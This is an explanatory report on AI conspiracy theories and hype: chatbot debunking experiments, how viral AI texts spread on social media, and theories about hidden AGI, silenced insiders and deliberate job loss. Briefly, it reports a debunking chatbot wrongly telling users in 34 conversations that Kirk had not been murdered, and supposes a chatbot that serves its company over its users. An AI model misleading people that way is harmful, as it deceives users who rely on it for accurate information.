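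Talking with a chatbot for about seven minutes lowered belief by 7 points out of 100 in both experiments, compared with chatting about cats and dogs. A list of 15 checked facts lowered it by only about 1 point. Because little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and pointing to reliable sources. This is encouraging for AI news, where the relevant facts may be known only inside a company. But the conversation did not raise trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, and in 34 conversations the chatbot wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. A chatbot with outdated information could make similar mistakes about an AI incident.

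None of these experiments could test how well a chatbot persuades people when it is defending the industry that built it, as it would be with conspiracy theories about AI. A person who thinks AI companies are lying has reason to distrust a company's chatbot about AI, even if they would believe it about the moon landing. Since people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade, the effect would probably be smaller among those who most suspect a plot.

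The accuracy instruction might also help less with beliefs about superintelligence. The researchers fact-checked the theories participants had chosen and found that 91 percent were false, so a chatbot that stuck to the facts had little to say in their favour. Nobody can fact-check a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and a claim about a company's secret plans may be impossible to check from outside. A chatbot could argue either side of such questions without saying anything false.

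### Does early counter-messaging work?

In June 2023, Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, called AI "a technology ready-made for conspiratorial thinking". RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) recommends acting before the theories take hold, stressing scientific and public agreement, warning people when they encounter misinformation, and repeatedly retracting false claims.

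The shooting experiments show that correction can work within days, but not that earlier is better, because people weren't randomly assigned to an early or late correction. The participants also already believed a theory, whereas Yeung wanted to reach people beforehand. The follow-ups come closer to testing Yeung's idea because they measured beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely than others to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people (their odds were about half as high). A month after Kirk's death, however, the conversation had no measurable effect on belief in theories about a church shooting in Michigan. Any protection against the next theory therefore seems weak or unreliable.

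There is less evidence that stressing expert agreement changes beliefs. Messages about consensus reliably change what people think experts believe, but have less effect on people's own views. Similarly, in the experiment by Dash and colleagues, repeated posts changed how much agreement people perceived but not what they believed. Stressing expert agreement could also backfire on anyone hoping to calm the public, because one of the best-known joint statements by AI researchers and executives says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it.

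A general warning is not enough to protect people. The consent form included a notice that the chatbot's information might not be accurate, but participants whose chatbot argued for a theory still moved 12 or 14 points towards it in the first two experiments. There was no comparison group without the notice, so the results can't show whether it helped at all. Specific correction worked much better, at least when it followed within minutes, but no experiment here tested whether repeating it adds anything. The weak result for the fact list suggests that how a correction is delivered matters a good deal. Getting suspicious people to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes is harder than publishing a page of facts.

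Yeung also proposed reassuring stories, such as presenting algorithms as "a mere reflection of ourselves" and comparing AI to the personal computer. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that convincing people that AI serves its users would help. But if a system serves the company first, that message would be misleading, and people who found out would have better reason to suspect the company than before.

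## How hype and conspiracy claims spread on social media

Many more people hear conspiracy theories than believe them. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Conspiratorial Claims and Institutional Distrust in Canada's Online Ecosystem* (2026) measures exposure and belief in Canada, using a national survey and more than 14 million social media posts. Nobody seems to have done the same for conspiracy theories about AI. The evidence on those is limited to a few studies of what people post about AI and the histories of some viral texts.

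### What Canadians have heard and what they believe

In the autumn of 2025, the observatory asked 1,459 Canadians whether they had heard each of eight claims and, if so, whether they thought it was true. Depending on the claim, between 29 and 63 percent had heard it, and between 8 and 21 percent of all respondents had heard it and thought it was probably or definitely true. For example, 63 percent had heard that public health threats are exaggerated to expand government control, but only 13 percent believed it (St. Denis, 2026, *A 'Tiny Minority' of Social Media Accounts Drive Canadian Conspiracy Content*).

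The eight claims concerned health, schools, the media, elections, a "deep state", digital identity, wildfires and climate data, and none was about AI. The closest claim was that the government uses digital IDs to secretly control Canadians. Theories about AI may spread differently, since many are newer and fewer people have already made up their minds about them.

The figures for belief are also rough. People who hadn't heard a claim didn't get the chance to agree with it, which makes the figures too low. But the most widely believed claim was that schools are indoctrinating children with radical gender ideology, which a person can believe without believing in any secret plan. The observatory gives the margin of error for "a comparable" random sample, which suggests its respondents came from an opt-in panel.

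People who use X at least weekly had heard more of the claims than average and were more likely to believe them:

| Weekly users of | Respondents | Claims heard (of 8) | Claims believed | Believed, as a share of those heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 270 | 4.37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| Bluesky | 126 | 4.34 | 0.90 | 21% |
| YouTube | 816 | 3.92 | 1.05 | 27% |
| TikTok | 376 | 3.84 | 0.92 | 24% |
| No platform weekly | 161 | 2.55 | 0.61 | 24% |
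| All respondents | 1,459 | 3.49 | 0.91 | 26% |

Bluesky users had heard almost exactly as many of the claims as X users, but believed no more of them than the average Canadian. So hearing a theory often isn't enough to make people believe it. Bluesky has attracted many people who left X for political reasons, and they may mostly hear these theories being mocked. The observatory suggests that people who already like such theories may choose X, or X's algorithm may promote the theories, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Mika Desblancs-Patel, one of the researchers, told St. Denis that X's role probably stems from changes Elon Musk made after buying the platform in 2022, including cuts to its safety team and paid boosts to visibility.

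For the second half of the study, the observatory collected posts from a list of 4,501 politicians, influencers, news outlets and other organisations on X, TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky between January 2023 and September 2025. It used language models to identify the claims in each post and classify whether the post supported one of the eight theories. About one post in 210 supported a theory. The 100 most active accounts produced 68 percent of these posts and received 90 percent of the views.

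That is a very high concentration, but attention on social media is always concentrated. The top 100 accounts also produced half of all posts on the same topics, including posts that rejected the theories. The list covers only prominent accounts, so the 68 percent is a share of their posts, not of all posts by Canadians. Facebook is missing because Meta makes its data hard to get. The automatic coding is also a weak point, because one of the models was trained partly on labels from another language model, and the observatory wasn't fully satisfied with how well it performed.

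Over 92 percent of the supporting posts were on X, but they received only 70 percent of the likes. TikTok had 3 percent of the posts and 20 percent of the likes, so an average TikTok video got about eight times as many likes as an average post on X. A single user can therefore greatly increase interest in a theory, as when two videos from one TikTok user caused interest in the digital ID theory to peak in February 2023.

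### Studies of posts about AI

Researchers have done much less to measure what people post about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still little large-scale research on AI discourse, partly because AI has had widespread public attention for only a few years.

*Memes > Doom*, a newsletter analysis, has the largest recent collection, with about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 that total over two billion views. The researchers searched for keywords connected with positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos. They then used two language models to sort the videos by stance and topic, and checked samples by hand. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one.

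Most videos embracing AI had little to do with the future of humanity. Among them, funny AI-generated clips and effects made up 43 percent, and career and productivity tips another 25 percent. Among the opposing videos, the biggest topics were the theft of artists' work (22 percent) and deepfakes and misinformation (19 percent), while existential risk made up 8 percent. If the three-to-one ratio of embracing to opposing videos also holds for views, existential risk accounted for only about 2 percent of views among videos that took a side.

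Many of the popular videos on existential risk showed well-known figures, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, giving their views, so the topic seems to reach these platforms from elsewhere. One of the stranger videos warned that AI "can be very demonic". The analysis had no separate category for conspiracy theories, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

Reddit looks gloomier. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) classified 38 percent of posts about chatbots as negative, 20 percent as positive and 42 percent as neutral. This is broadly compatible with the result for videos, because the same person could post a dancing panda, which counts as embracing AI, and complain that the latest update made a chatbot worse, which counts as negative. Neither post would show what that person believes about superintelligence.

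A smaller but more relevant study, *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), examined 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. People often described the danger as a chain of harms ending in the collapse of society. They also pointed one another to what others were saying, so worries in one thread were used to support worries in the next. Because people join a forum about the dangers of AI when they are already worried, the study describes how worried people talk but doesn't measure how common they are.

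This suggests that the end of the world is a minor topic in everyday posts about AI. The topic reaches a mass audience in bursts, when a single text goes viral.

### Four texts that went viral

Four texts about the near future of AI got unusual attention between April 2025 and June 2026. Three are scenarios, each describing one way events could unfold, and the fourth makes claims of fact.

| Text | Published | What it describes | Presented as |
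|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence within a few years, with human extinction in one of two endings | Scenario |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | February 2026 | AI that already does the author's technical work and will soon do other people's | Fact and warning |
| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | February 2026 | Mass unemployment among office workers and a market crash | Scenario |
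| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | A Europe that falls behind in AI and depends on the United States | Scenario |

This section includes these cases because they are the best-documented examples of how claims about imminent AI spread. None is a conspiracy theory, because none blames a secret plot for what is happening now.

#### *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance has said that he read *AI 2027*, according to *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026). Mike Pearl, who once wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, thinks the genre should die. In his account, writers of such stories start with an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, and he says readers take the story as a prediction even when the writer is open about this. Pearl told readers of his own book not to base decisions on it, and some of them asked him for advice anyway.

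Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). Adding vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. However, the same ending can come about in many other ways, so an exact sequence of events can be very unlikely even if superintelligence by the end of the decade is not.

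Calling *AI 2027* fiction also leaves out its real forecasts, which include dates and probabilities that anyone can check. These forecasts have been revised several times. Readers were mistaken if they took the title as a firm prediction or assumed that it wasn't meant seriously.

#### "Something Big Is Happening"

The second text is nonfiction. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which Fortune published in shortened form, compares the present to February 2020, when few people had noticed the coronavirus. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, writes that AI now does all the technical work of his job and that he can leave it alone for four hours and return to a finished product. He writes that the same will soon happen in law, finance, medicine and other fields. He insists that "we're not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened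 to people in the industry.

Shumer's essay mixes at least three kinds of claim. His account of his own work is testimony, which he is in a good position to give. The claim that AI would soon be able to do most work on a screen is a forecast, although the essay denies this. The advice to pay for a better chatbot and follow Shumer on X is close to marketing. Brown describes the essay's aim more kindly in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, as a rallying cry for people who don't follow the technology.

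The post had over 20 million views within a day and 65 million within about two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. In *AI could kill all humans!*, Stewartson (2026) later put the total at well over 100 million.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected most strongly to the essay's claims about reliability. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he calls the essay "weaponized hype" and points out that it contains no actual data. METR's measurements partly supported him at the time. Two months after the essay, the best AI still failed one time in five on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, whereas Shumer described apps with tens of thousands of lines of code that were "usually perfect". AI has become much more capable since then, so the essay has proved more accurate about the general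 direction of AI progress than about what AI could do in February.

Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* collects other reactions. The editor Jeffrey Bilbro called the essay "AI-generated word salad" from somebody with an interest in hype. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle replied to such complaints that if AI could write something that caused this firestorm, that was evidence for Shumer's thesis. The reaction is some evidence that AI can write a popular post, but not much evidence about how soon AI will replace lawyers.

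#### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

Less than two weeks later, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo written as if in June 2028. In its fictional scenario, unemployment has risen to 10.2 percent and US shares have fallen by 38 percent. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how this happens in the scenario. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. Laid-off workers stop spending and default on their mortgages. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computers instead of returning to ordinary consumers.

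The firm's memo opened with the words "a scenario, not a prediction", according to the copy in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the investor Michael Burry shared it anyway with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", and credits the memo with moving the Dow Jones share index by 821 points. IBM's shares fell by nearly 13 percent.

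Whether the memo caused the fall is uncertain. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) points out that the memo had already gone viral when people "suddenly cited" it as the reason for a mid-afternoon sell-off, and asks whether the sell-off was really about AI. Fortune (2026) wrote only that the memo "seemingly" sparked the volatility. Even if the memo did cause the fall, that wouldn't show that traders believed the story, because a trader who thinks the memo is nonsense but expects others to panic has a good reason to sell first.

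Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year, which is evidence against the idea that the collapse had already begun, but only weak evidence against a story set in 2028. Citadel's better argument was that replacing office workers quickly would take far more computing power, which would push up the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people once the computers cost more than the workers. How well this would protect jobs depends on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong saw a milder possibility between the story and the rebuttal, a repeat of the early industrial revolution in Britain, when output per person grew while wages stagnated.

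In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the reaction to the one that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. The comparison fits in a way Krugman may not have intended, because historians have since disputed how many listeners panicked. In 1938, too, newspapers had reason to treat a large audience as a frightened one.

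#### *Europe 2031*

The most recent of the four, *Europe 2031*, is a story of nearly 20,000 words about two fictional characters who watch Europe fall behind. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, the European Union ends up as a permanent technological vassal of the United States. *Europe 2031* explains that it uses fiction because people need to feel what AI could do, not just read about it in the abstract. It adds that the fiction is not meant as something to hide behind, and that it almost certainly gets things wrong. A newsletter post by one of its writers, also titled *Europe 2031*, calls the story "an exercise in disciplined imagination" and not a prediction.

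ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026) reports that the scenario came out a day before the Trump administration decided to block Anthropic's Fable model. The decision made a story about depending on American AI especially timely. Pearl cites a Guardian report that members of the European Parliament read the story and that it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats, which Pearl finds frightening. But the same report describes a debate about whether Europe needs its own technology, so these readers seem to have treated the story as a policy argument, as intended. The Parliament Magazine describes a split among Europe's AI experts over that argument.

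View counts are a poor guide to influence here. In the most viewed text, Shumer asked individuals to use AI more. The scenarios by Citrini and the European group had lower reported view counts or none, but they reached investors and politicians who could act on them.

### Why some posts spread so far

People usually give four explanations for the spread of hype and conspiracy claims: writers earn money from views, platforms promote whatever holds attention, readers trust insiders, and opponents spread the claims by attacking them. The evidence for these explanations varies a good deal.

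#### Payment by views

X pays some authors based on how many paying subscribers see their posts in the main feed, according to a company statement quoted by Communicate. A subscriber who thinks the author is a fraud earns the author as much as one who believes the post, so accuracy increases an author's income only if it brings in more views.

In January 2026, X also offered a million dollars for the best long article of the month. Social Media Today reported that the company would judge entries "primarily" by how often they appeared in the feeds of verified users. It later reported that the winning article alleged corruption in government spending. The entry with the most likes and shares, a self-help article by Dan Koe, had less than a quarter of the winner's views, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. X gave Koe's article a smaller prize.

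These rules create an incentive to write alarming things, but they aren't evidence that anyone did so for the money. Shumer's essay appeared after the contest had closed, and nobody has shown what he earned from it, if anything. As the head of an AI company, he would have gained from the attention in any case.

Some creators use AI to mass-produce conspiracy videos because platforms pay for high view counts, according to a Financial Times report, apparently from 2024, that Today in the Markets reposted as *Why AI conspiracy videos are spamming social media*. In one video, a cloned voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan announced that the state was hiding an asteroid on course for Earth. Abbie Richards, who tracks these videos for Media Matters, said they follow a formula, opening with an outrageous line and then introducing an invented rugged hero who discovers a secret. TikTok said that conspiracy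 theories can't earn money on its app.

Campaigners can also pay for an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the AI safety group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video that it paid an established creator to make with it. So part of the attention to AI risk on YouTube reflects campaigners' budgets and the popularity of the creators they hire, as well as public interest in the subject.

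#### Ranking by engagement

Social media platforms estimate how likely each user is to read, like or answer a post, and show the posts with the highest estimates first rather than in chronological order. If the first viewers react strongly, the platform shows the post to more people, whose reactions affect how widely it is shown next.

In such a loop, small differences in appeal can lead to large differences in reach. Suppose a post starts with 10,000 views, and each view leads to an average of *r* more through shares and recommendations. As long as *r* is below 1, the total comes to 10,000/(1 − *r*). That is 1 million views if *r* is 0.99 and 100 million if *r* is 0.9999. Each view of the second post leads to only about 1 percent more new views, but the post gets a hundred times as many views in total. In reality *r* changes from hour to hour, and popular posts grow quickly before they fade,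 but small differences can still have this effect.

Warnings from people who resign from AI companies seem to vary widely in how far they spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post in September 2026, which passed 100 million views, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post from May 2024, when he left OpenAI, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from February 2026, when he left Anthropic, had about 1 million. Lichtenberg overstates the similarity in calling Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, since Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Still, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got far fewer views than Coxon's.

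Lichtenberg offers two reasons for the difference. One is the public mood, since opposition to data centres had grown into a majority during 2026. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade: people find a claim more plausible because they keep meeting it, so they repeat it, and others meet it more often. A cascade can carry a true claim as well as a false one. (The experiment on reworded posts by Dash and colleagues found little effect of repetition on belief, but it lasted only one sitting.)

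The public mood can't be the whole explanation, because Shumer's essay got its huge audience in the same month that Sharma's resignation got about 1 million views. X does rank posts, but outsiders can't see how its software weighs different signals, so the role of ranking is hard to test, and it is a guess that the ranking favoured these texts over equally interesting ones. The Canadian researchers think that amplification by X probably explains part of its large share of conspiracy posts, but they didn't test this. They recommend that platforms publish how their algorithms rank posts.

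#### Insiders as witnesses

All these authors present themselves as industry insiders. Shumer writes "I live in this world" and says that he has been giving friends a polite version because the honest one makes him sound mad. *Europe 2031* lists the governments its authors have advised. Coxon's warning got attention partly because he had worked at two of the leading companies.

Shumer's contrast between a polite version and an honest one deserves some suspicion, because it works equally well for true and false claims. He uses it to tell readers that they are about to learn something others are keeping from them, and many conspiracy videos begin the same way. But anyone could pay 20 dollars to test Shumer's claims on their own work, as he urged them to do, while nobody can check whether Rogan's secret asteroid exists.

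Readers probably give insiders more weight, but these cases only weakly support the idea that this makes a post go viral. Leike had led safety work at OpenAI, and Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic. Shumer was further from the research than either and by his own account had almost no influence on where AI was going, yet his essay reached a far larger audience. Being an insider may help a post spread, but it isn't enough. Researchers could test the effect by showing everyone the same text and varying only the description of its author.

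#### Quotation by opponents

People who attack a post often spread it. On X, a user can quote a post with a comment above it, so the user's followers see both. Newspapers and newsletters also spread claims by criticising them. Fortune published Shumer's essay on 11 February and a reply with the same opening words nine days later. The reply, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), argued that he had got nothing else right. Marcus put the essay's view count in the title of his criticism. The report on Citadel's rebuttal had to retell Citrini's scenario at length before explaining what was wrong with it.

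The clearest example of a critic spreading the claims he attacks is Jim Stewartson, who regards the warnings about AI as psychological manipulation. To attack Coxon and Hubinger, he reproduced Hubinger's whole post, including the sentence that AI could kill all humans, so any subscriber who had missed the news would have learned of it from him.

Opponents clearly pass these texts on, but nobody has published what share of the total audience they account for. Supporters quote posts too, and Hubinger's post, which had 37.2 million views, endorsed Coxon's. Critics who reply to a misleading text show it to more people, but if they stay silent, it goes unanswered among those who have already seen it. The post Marcus replied to already had 50 million views, so silence would have achieved little.

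### Why a view count isn't a count of believers

Writers regularly count each view as a different person. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* states that the views of Shumer's essay amounted to more than a third of X's users, and Linas writes that 16 million people read Citrini's memo on X. The Canadian figures show how misleading this can be. The posts that supported the eight theories had 5.8 billion views, or about 140 for every person in Canada, so many of the viewers must have been abroad, and many must have seen dozens of the posts.

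A post may persuade far fewer people than its view count suggests. Suppose a post gets 100 million views and each person sees it four times on average, so it reaches 25 million people. If a fifth of them read beyond the first lines, it has 5 million readers. If 30 percent of those readers find it convincing, that is 1.5 million people, and if two-thirds of them already agreed, the post has persuaded 500,000, or one person for every 200 views. The assumptions after the view count are invented, but none is unreasonable.

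Likes are a slightly better sign of approval than views, but they are rare. Hubinger's post had 54,600 likes, about one for every 680 views. Shumer's essay had 53,000 likes at 33 million views, about one for every 620. Nearly everyone who saw the posts gave no sign of what they thought, and most people who agree with a post don't bother to like it, so these ratios don't measure belief either.

View counts are also an uncertain guide to what people want. A reader of *Memes > Doom* commented that a video can have 2 million views and a comment section full of people calling it slop, and the analysis would still count it as embracing AI. The three-to-one ratio may therefore reflect what is cheap to produce more than what the public thinks.

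In the Canadian study, the most viewed theory was not the most believed. Posts claiming that the media conspire with political elites had 2.57 billion views, and 16 percent of Canadians believed the claim. More Canadians, 21 percent, believed the claim about gender indoctrination in schools, although posts about it had fewer than 700 million views. People can pick up a belief from friends, family or television, and a theory needs little promotion if it fits what they already think.

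Posts may even spread further while being less believable. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through the platform's Community Notes. They used a language model to find the posts that contained AI-generated material, about 5 percent. These were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, although they were slightly less believable. The study covers falsehoods made with AI, not claims about AI, and a language model rather than human readers rated believability, on a sample of 3,000 posts. But it makes sense that people share a fake video because it is funny or amazing, without caring much whether it is real.

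Coxon's post drew about as many views as an earlier self-help article by Dan Koe. Stewartson counted 158 million views for Coxon's post two days after it appeared, and MEXC reports that Koe's article had 170 million in January 2026. View counts like these do not measure how much a post influenced its readers.

View counts can also understate how many people a claim reached. They leave out everyone who heard about Coxon on television, read Shumer in Fortune or got a summary of *AI 2027* from a colleague. A claim can therefore be known to more people than its view count suggests but believed by fewer. To find out how many people a text convinced, researchers would have to survey a random sample of the public before and after it appeared, including people who never saw it. Nobody did this for any of the four texts, and it is now too late to run the first survey.

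## Recurring conspiracy explanations of AI news

None of the four viral texts alleges a secret plot, but many people explain AI news that way. Four explanations recur: that a company is hiding a finished machine, that somebody is silencing the insiders who would expose it, that companies and governments are deliberately destroying jobs, and that data centres have a secret purpose. Each starts from something that really happened, and one can usually identify where it goes beyond the evidence.

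### The finished machine is being hidden

In June 2022, Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased Google AI system. ABC7 reported that Lemoine had exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA and believed it had become conscious. He also said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, according to Lodewick's *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022). Google fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security rules.

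Google said that LaMDA had gone through 11 reviews and that Lemoine's claims were "wholly unfounded", according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had no such interest because Google had fired her too, also disagreed with Lemoine. She thought systems like LaMDA model how people express intentions in text but have no intentions themselves.

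Lemoine claimed that Google's chatbot was conscious, not that it was superintelligent. To treat his story as evidence of a hidden superhuman machine, a reader has to assume that a conscious machine must be very capable, and that Google fired him because he was right. The first assumption is doubtful, since a mouse can probably feel pain but can't write software. The firing seems to confirm the second, but Google would also have fired an engineer who published confidential conversations and was wrong about the chatbot.

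Letting outsiders use the system is a good way to test such a theory. Google did so in March 2023, when it launched the chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so the launch couldn't settle Lemoine's own claim. But Bard made the usual chatbot mistakes, which are hard to reconcile with a superhuman mind.

Stewartson uses the same episode to argue the opposite, that companies are faking a mind rather than hiding one. He thinks Google was right to fire Lemoine, but writes that OpenAI and Anthropic then embraced the myth of a hidden being inside the machine and built on it.

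The rumours of November 2023 had more evidence behind them. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Fortune (2023) noted that the board gave only vague reasons. The board's powers included firing him if it thought the company was selling dangerous AI too quickly. Reuters then reported, in a story the South China Morning Post ran as *Before CEO Altman's firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, that several researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. After Reuters contacted the company, OpenAI acknowledged in an internal email that it had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star").

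The Q* project was real, but the letter warning about it may not have existed. *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter*, in The Peak, says that Reuters and The Information both reported the warning without having seen the letter, and that a source told The Verge there was no letter. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* describes a modest breakthrough. The model could solve maths problems at grade-school level, though some researchers thought this could be a step towards AGI.

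People connected the news with an older rumour. In September, an account called Jimmy Apples had posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". Altman repeated the line on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was only playing along with the meme, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q-Star*. After the firing, Elon Musk asked publicly what had scared Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, enough to want Altman gone. Because Musk asked a question, readers had no claim to fact-check and could supply their own answers. A finished AGI would explain the firing, the board's vagueness and the secret project, but a quarrel between the directors and their chief executive would explain the first two just as well.

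Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry. That September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and press reports traced it to the same project. The researchers who were excited about Q* had good reason to be, because this method became very important. But o1 was not AGI, and anyone could subscribe to it ten months after the Q* reports.

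Companies usually test a model for weeks or months before releasing it, so they often have a better one than the public can use. The theory that OpenAI has hidden AGI since November 2023 requires a far larger gap, which gets harder to believe with time. If it were true, OpenAI would have spent three years letting Google and Anthropic compete with it, while paying researchers to do work that the AGI could have done. Rivals overtaking OpenAI is strong evidence against the theory, unless believers claim that the rivals are part of the conspiracy.

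### Insiders are silenced

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for four years and left in August 2024. In October he told the New York Times that he believed the company was breaking copyright law in how it trained its models. On 26 November, police found Balaji, who was 26, dead from a gunshot wound in his San Francisco apartment.

The authorities ruled Suchir Balaji's death a suicide and released their full report on 14 February 2025. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) describe the evidence in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide*. The apartment's only door was deadbolted, nobody could have got in through the windows, and there were no signs of forced entry. Balaji had no injuries other than the gunshot wound. The gun was his, and examiners found gunshot residue on both of his hands. The medical examiner found no evidence of any other cause or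 manner of death, and the police closed the case.

Balaji's parents dispute this finding and believe somebody killed him. They commissioned two independent forensic reports, which they say raise questions about the blood spatter and the lack of a suicide note. After the official report came out, his mother, Poornima Ramarao, wrote that it contained "tons of inconsistencies", Futurism reported. She cited a private autopsy that found the wound inconsistent with suicide, and said the family had sent a hair from the apartment for testing.

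The theory that spread online went further, alleging that somebody had assassinated Balaji because he had agreed to testify against OpenAI in a lawsuit. ABC7 News described a "flood" of such claims. They rest mainly on timing, since he died a month after he went public. Any particular critic is unlikely to die so soon after making a public accusation, but thousands of people criticise large companies every year, and the public only hears about the timing when one of them dies. The New York Times had already published his main accusation, so his death couldn't have kept it secret, although it did prevent him from testifying.

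Officials' delay in releasing the evidence behind their finding helped the theory spread. KQED reported that the full report took eleven weeks and that the parents had to sue the city for the records. In the meantime, Ramarao posted about the case on X, where Musk replied that it didn't seem like a suicide, and she appeared on Tucker Carlson's show.

The parents' case differs from the rumours because they hired experts and made claims that others can check. An outside panel of pathologists with access to all the material could examine the disputed wound and blood spatter, and the hair may show whether another person was there. The locked door is the strongest published evidence against murder. But if people treat every panel that upholds the official finding as part of the cover-up, no evidence could refute the theory.

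The broader theory that AI companies silence their critics by force must also explain why other critics have kept speaking publicly. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities six months before Balaji died, and Coxon's warning received over 100 million views. OpenAI did use contracts to try to silence former employees.

### Jobs are being destroyed on purpose

The claim that companies build AI to make people dependent on the state grew out of layoffs and public statements by AI executives, rather than from a single event. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* reports that Altman told the podcaster Theo Von he was still "kind of excited" about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The New Republic reports that the founders of the startup Mechanize want to automate all work within 30 years, and that one of them has suggested a basic income could support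 the people they replace.

*The AI Prison Planet* (DeWeese, 2026) shows how a writer can build a plot from such statements. DeWeese starts with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million jobs, and quotes Altman and Musk on the payments that might follow. He then adds digital currencies, which a government could program to restrict what people buy, and argues that together these would let the state cut off anyone who disobeyed. He attributes all of this to a "globalist plot" that he says he has warned about for decades, beginning with a United Nations environmental plan from 1992. Reusing an old theory in this way is one of the warning signs that Dentith describes.

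Much of this is a reasonable worry about power. People who live on a state payment would have less bargaining power than people whose work is needed, and a government could abuse that. The worry becomes a conspiracy theory when people treat an expected side effect as the goal. Altman expects AI to eliminate jobs and proposes a remedy, but believers in the theory think jobs are being eliminated in order to bring in the remedy.

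DeWeese's own example suggests that Oracle cut jobs to pay for something it considered more profitable, a simpler motive than a secret plan to make its former employees obedient. He writes that Oracle laid off 30,000 employees by email and expected the savings to provide 8 to 10 billion dollars for data centres.

The theory spread through podcasts and political magazines. *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, by the progressive watchdog group Media Matters, collects examples from spring 2026. The podcaster Jimmy Dore accused the government and AI developers of jointly building a surveillance state and keeping people out of work. An essay in Blaze Media, *Why universal basic income is a Trojan horse for globalist control*, adds a religious version, in which supporters of a basic income are steering people towards worshipping machines. Several other commentators quoted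 by Media Matters predicted mass unemployment without claiming that anyone wanted it.

The executives' proposals differ, which would be surprising if they shared a plan. Altman has moved from supporting a basic income to supporting a form of public ownership of AI, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for relief that might include a basic income, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, which summarises a Washington Post article. Most such schemes would need large taxes, presumably on companies like theirs. It would be odd for executives to want this if they aimed to rule over everyone else, although they might accept the taxes to avoid a revolt.

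Altman also helped pay for basic income trials that began in 2020. Fortune (2026) reports that participants generally kept working and spent more on basic needs and on other people. This is some evidence that modest payments don't make people idle, but it can't show what would happen if there were no jobs.

Companies' decisions are a better test of their motives. If they automate to save money, they can be expected to keep human workers wherever those are cheaper or better. If they want to make people dependent, they can be expected to replace workers even at a loss, and to lobby for a state income while opposing alternatives such as giving citizens shares in AI companies. Internal documents showing that several companies had agreed to do this would be strong evidence for the plot.

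### Data centres serve a concealed purpose

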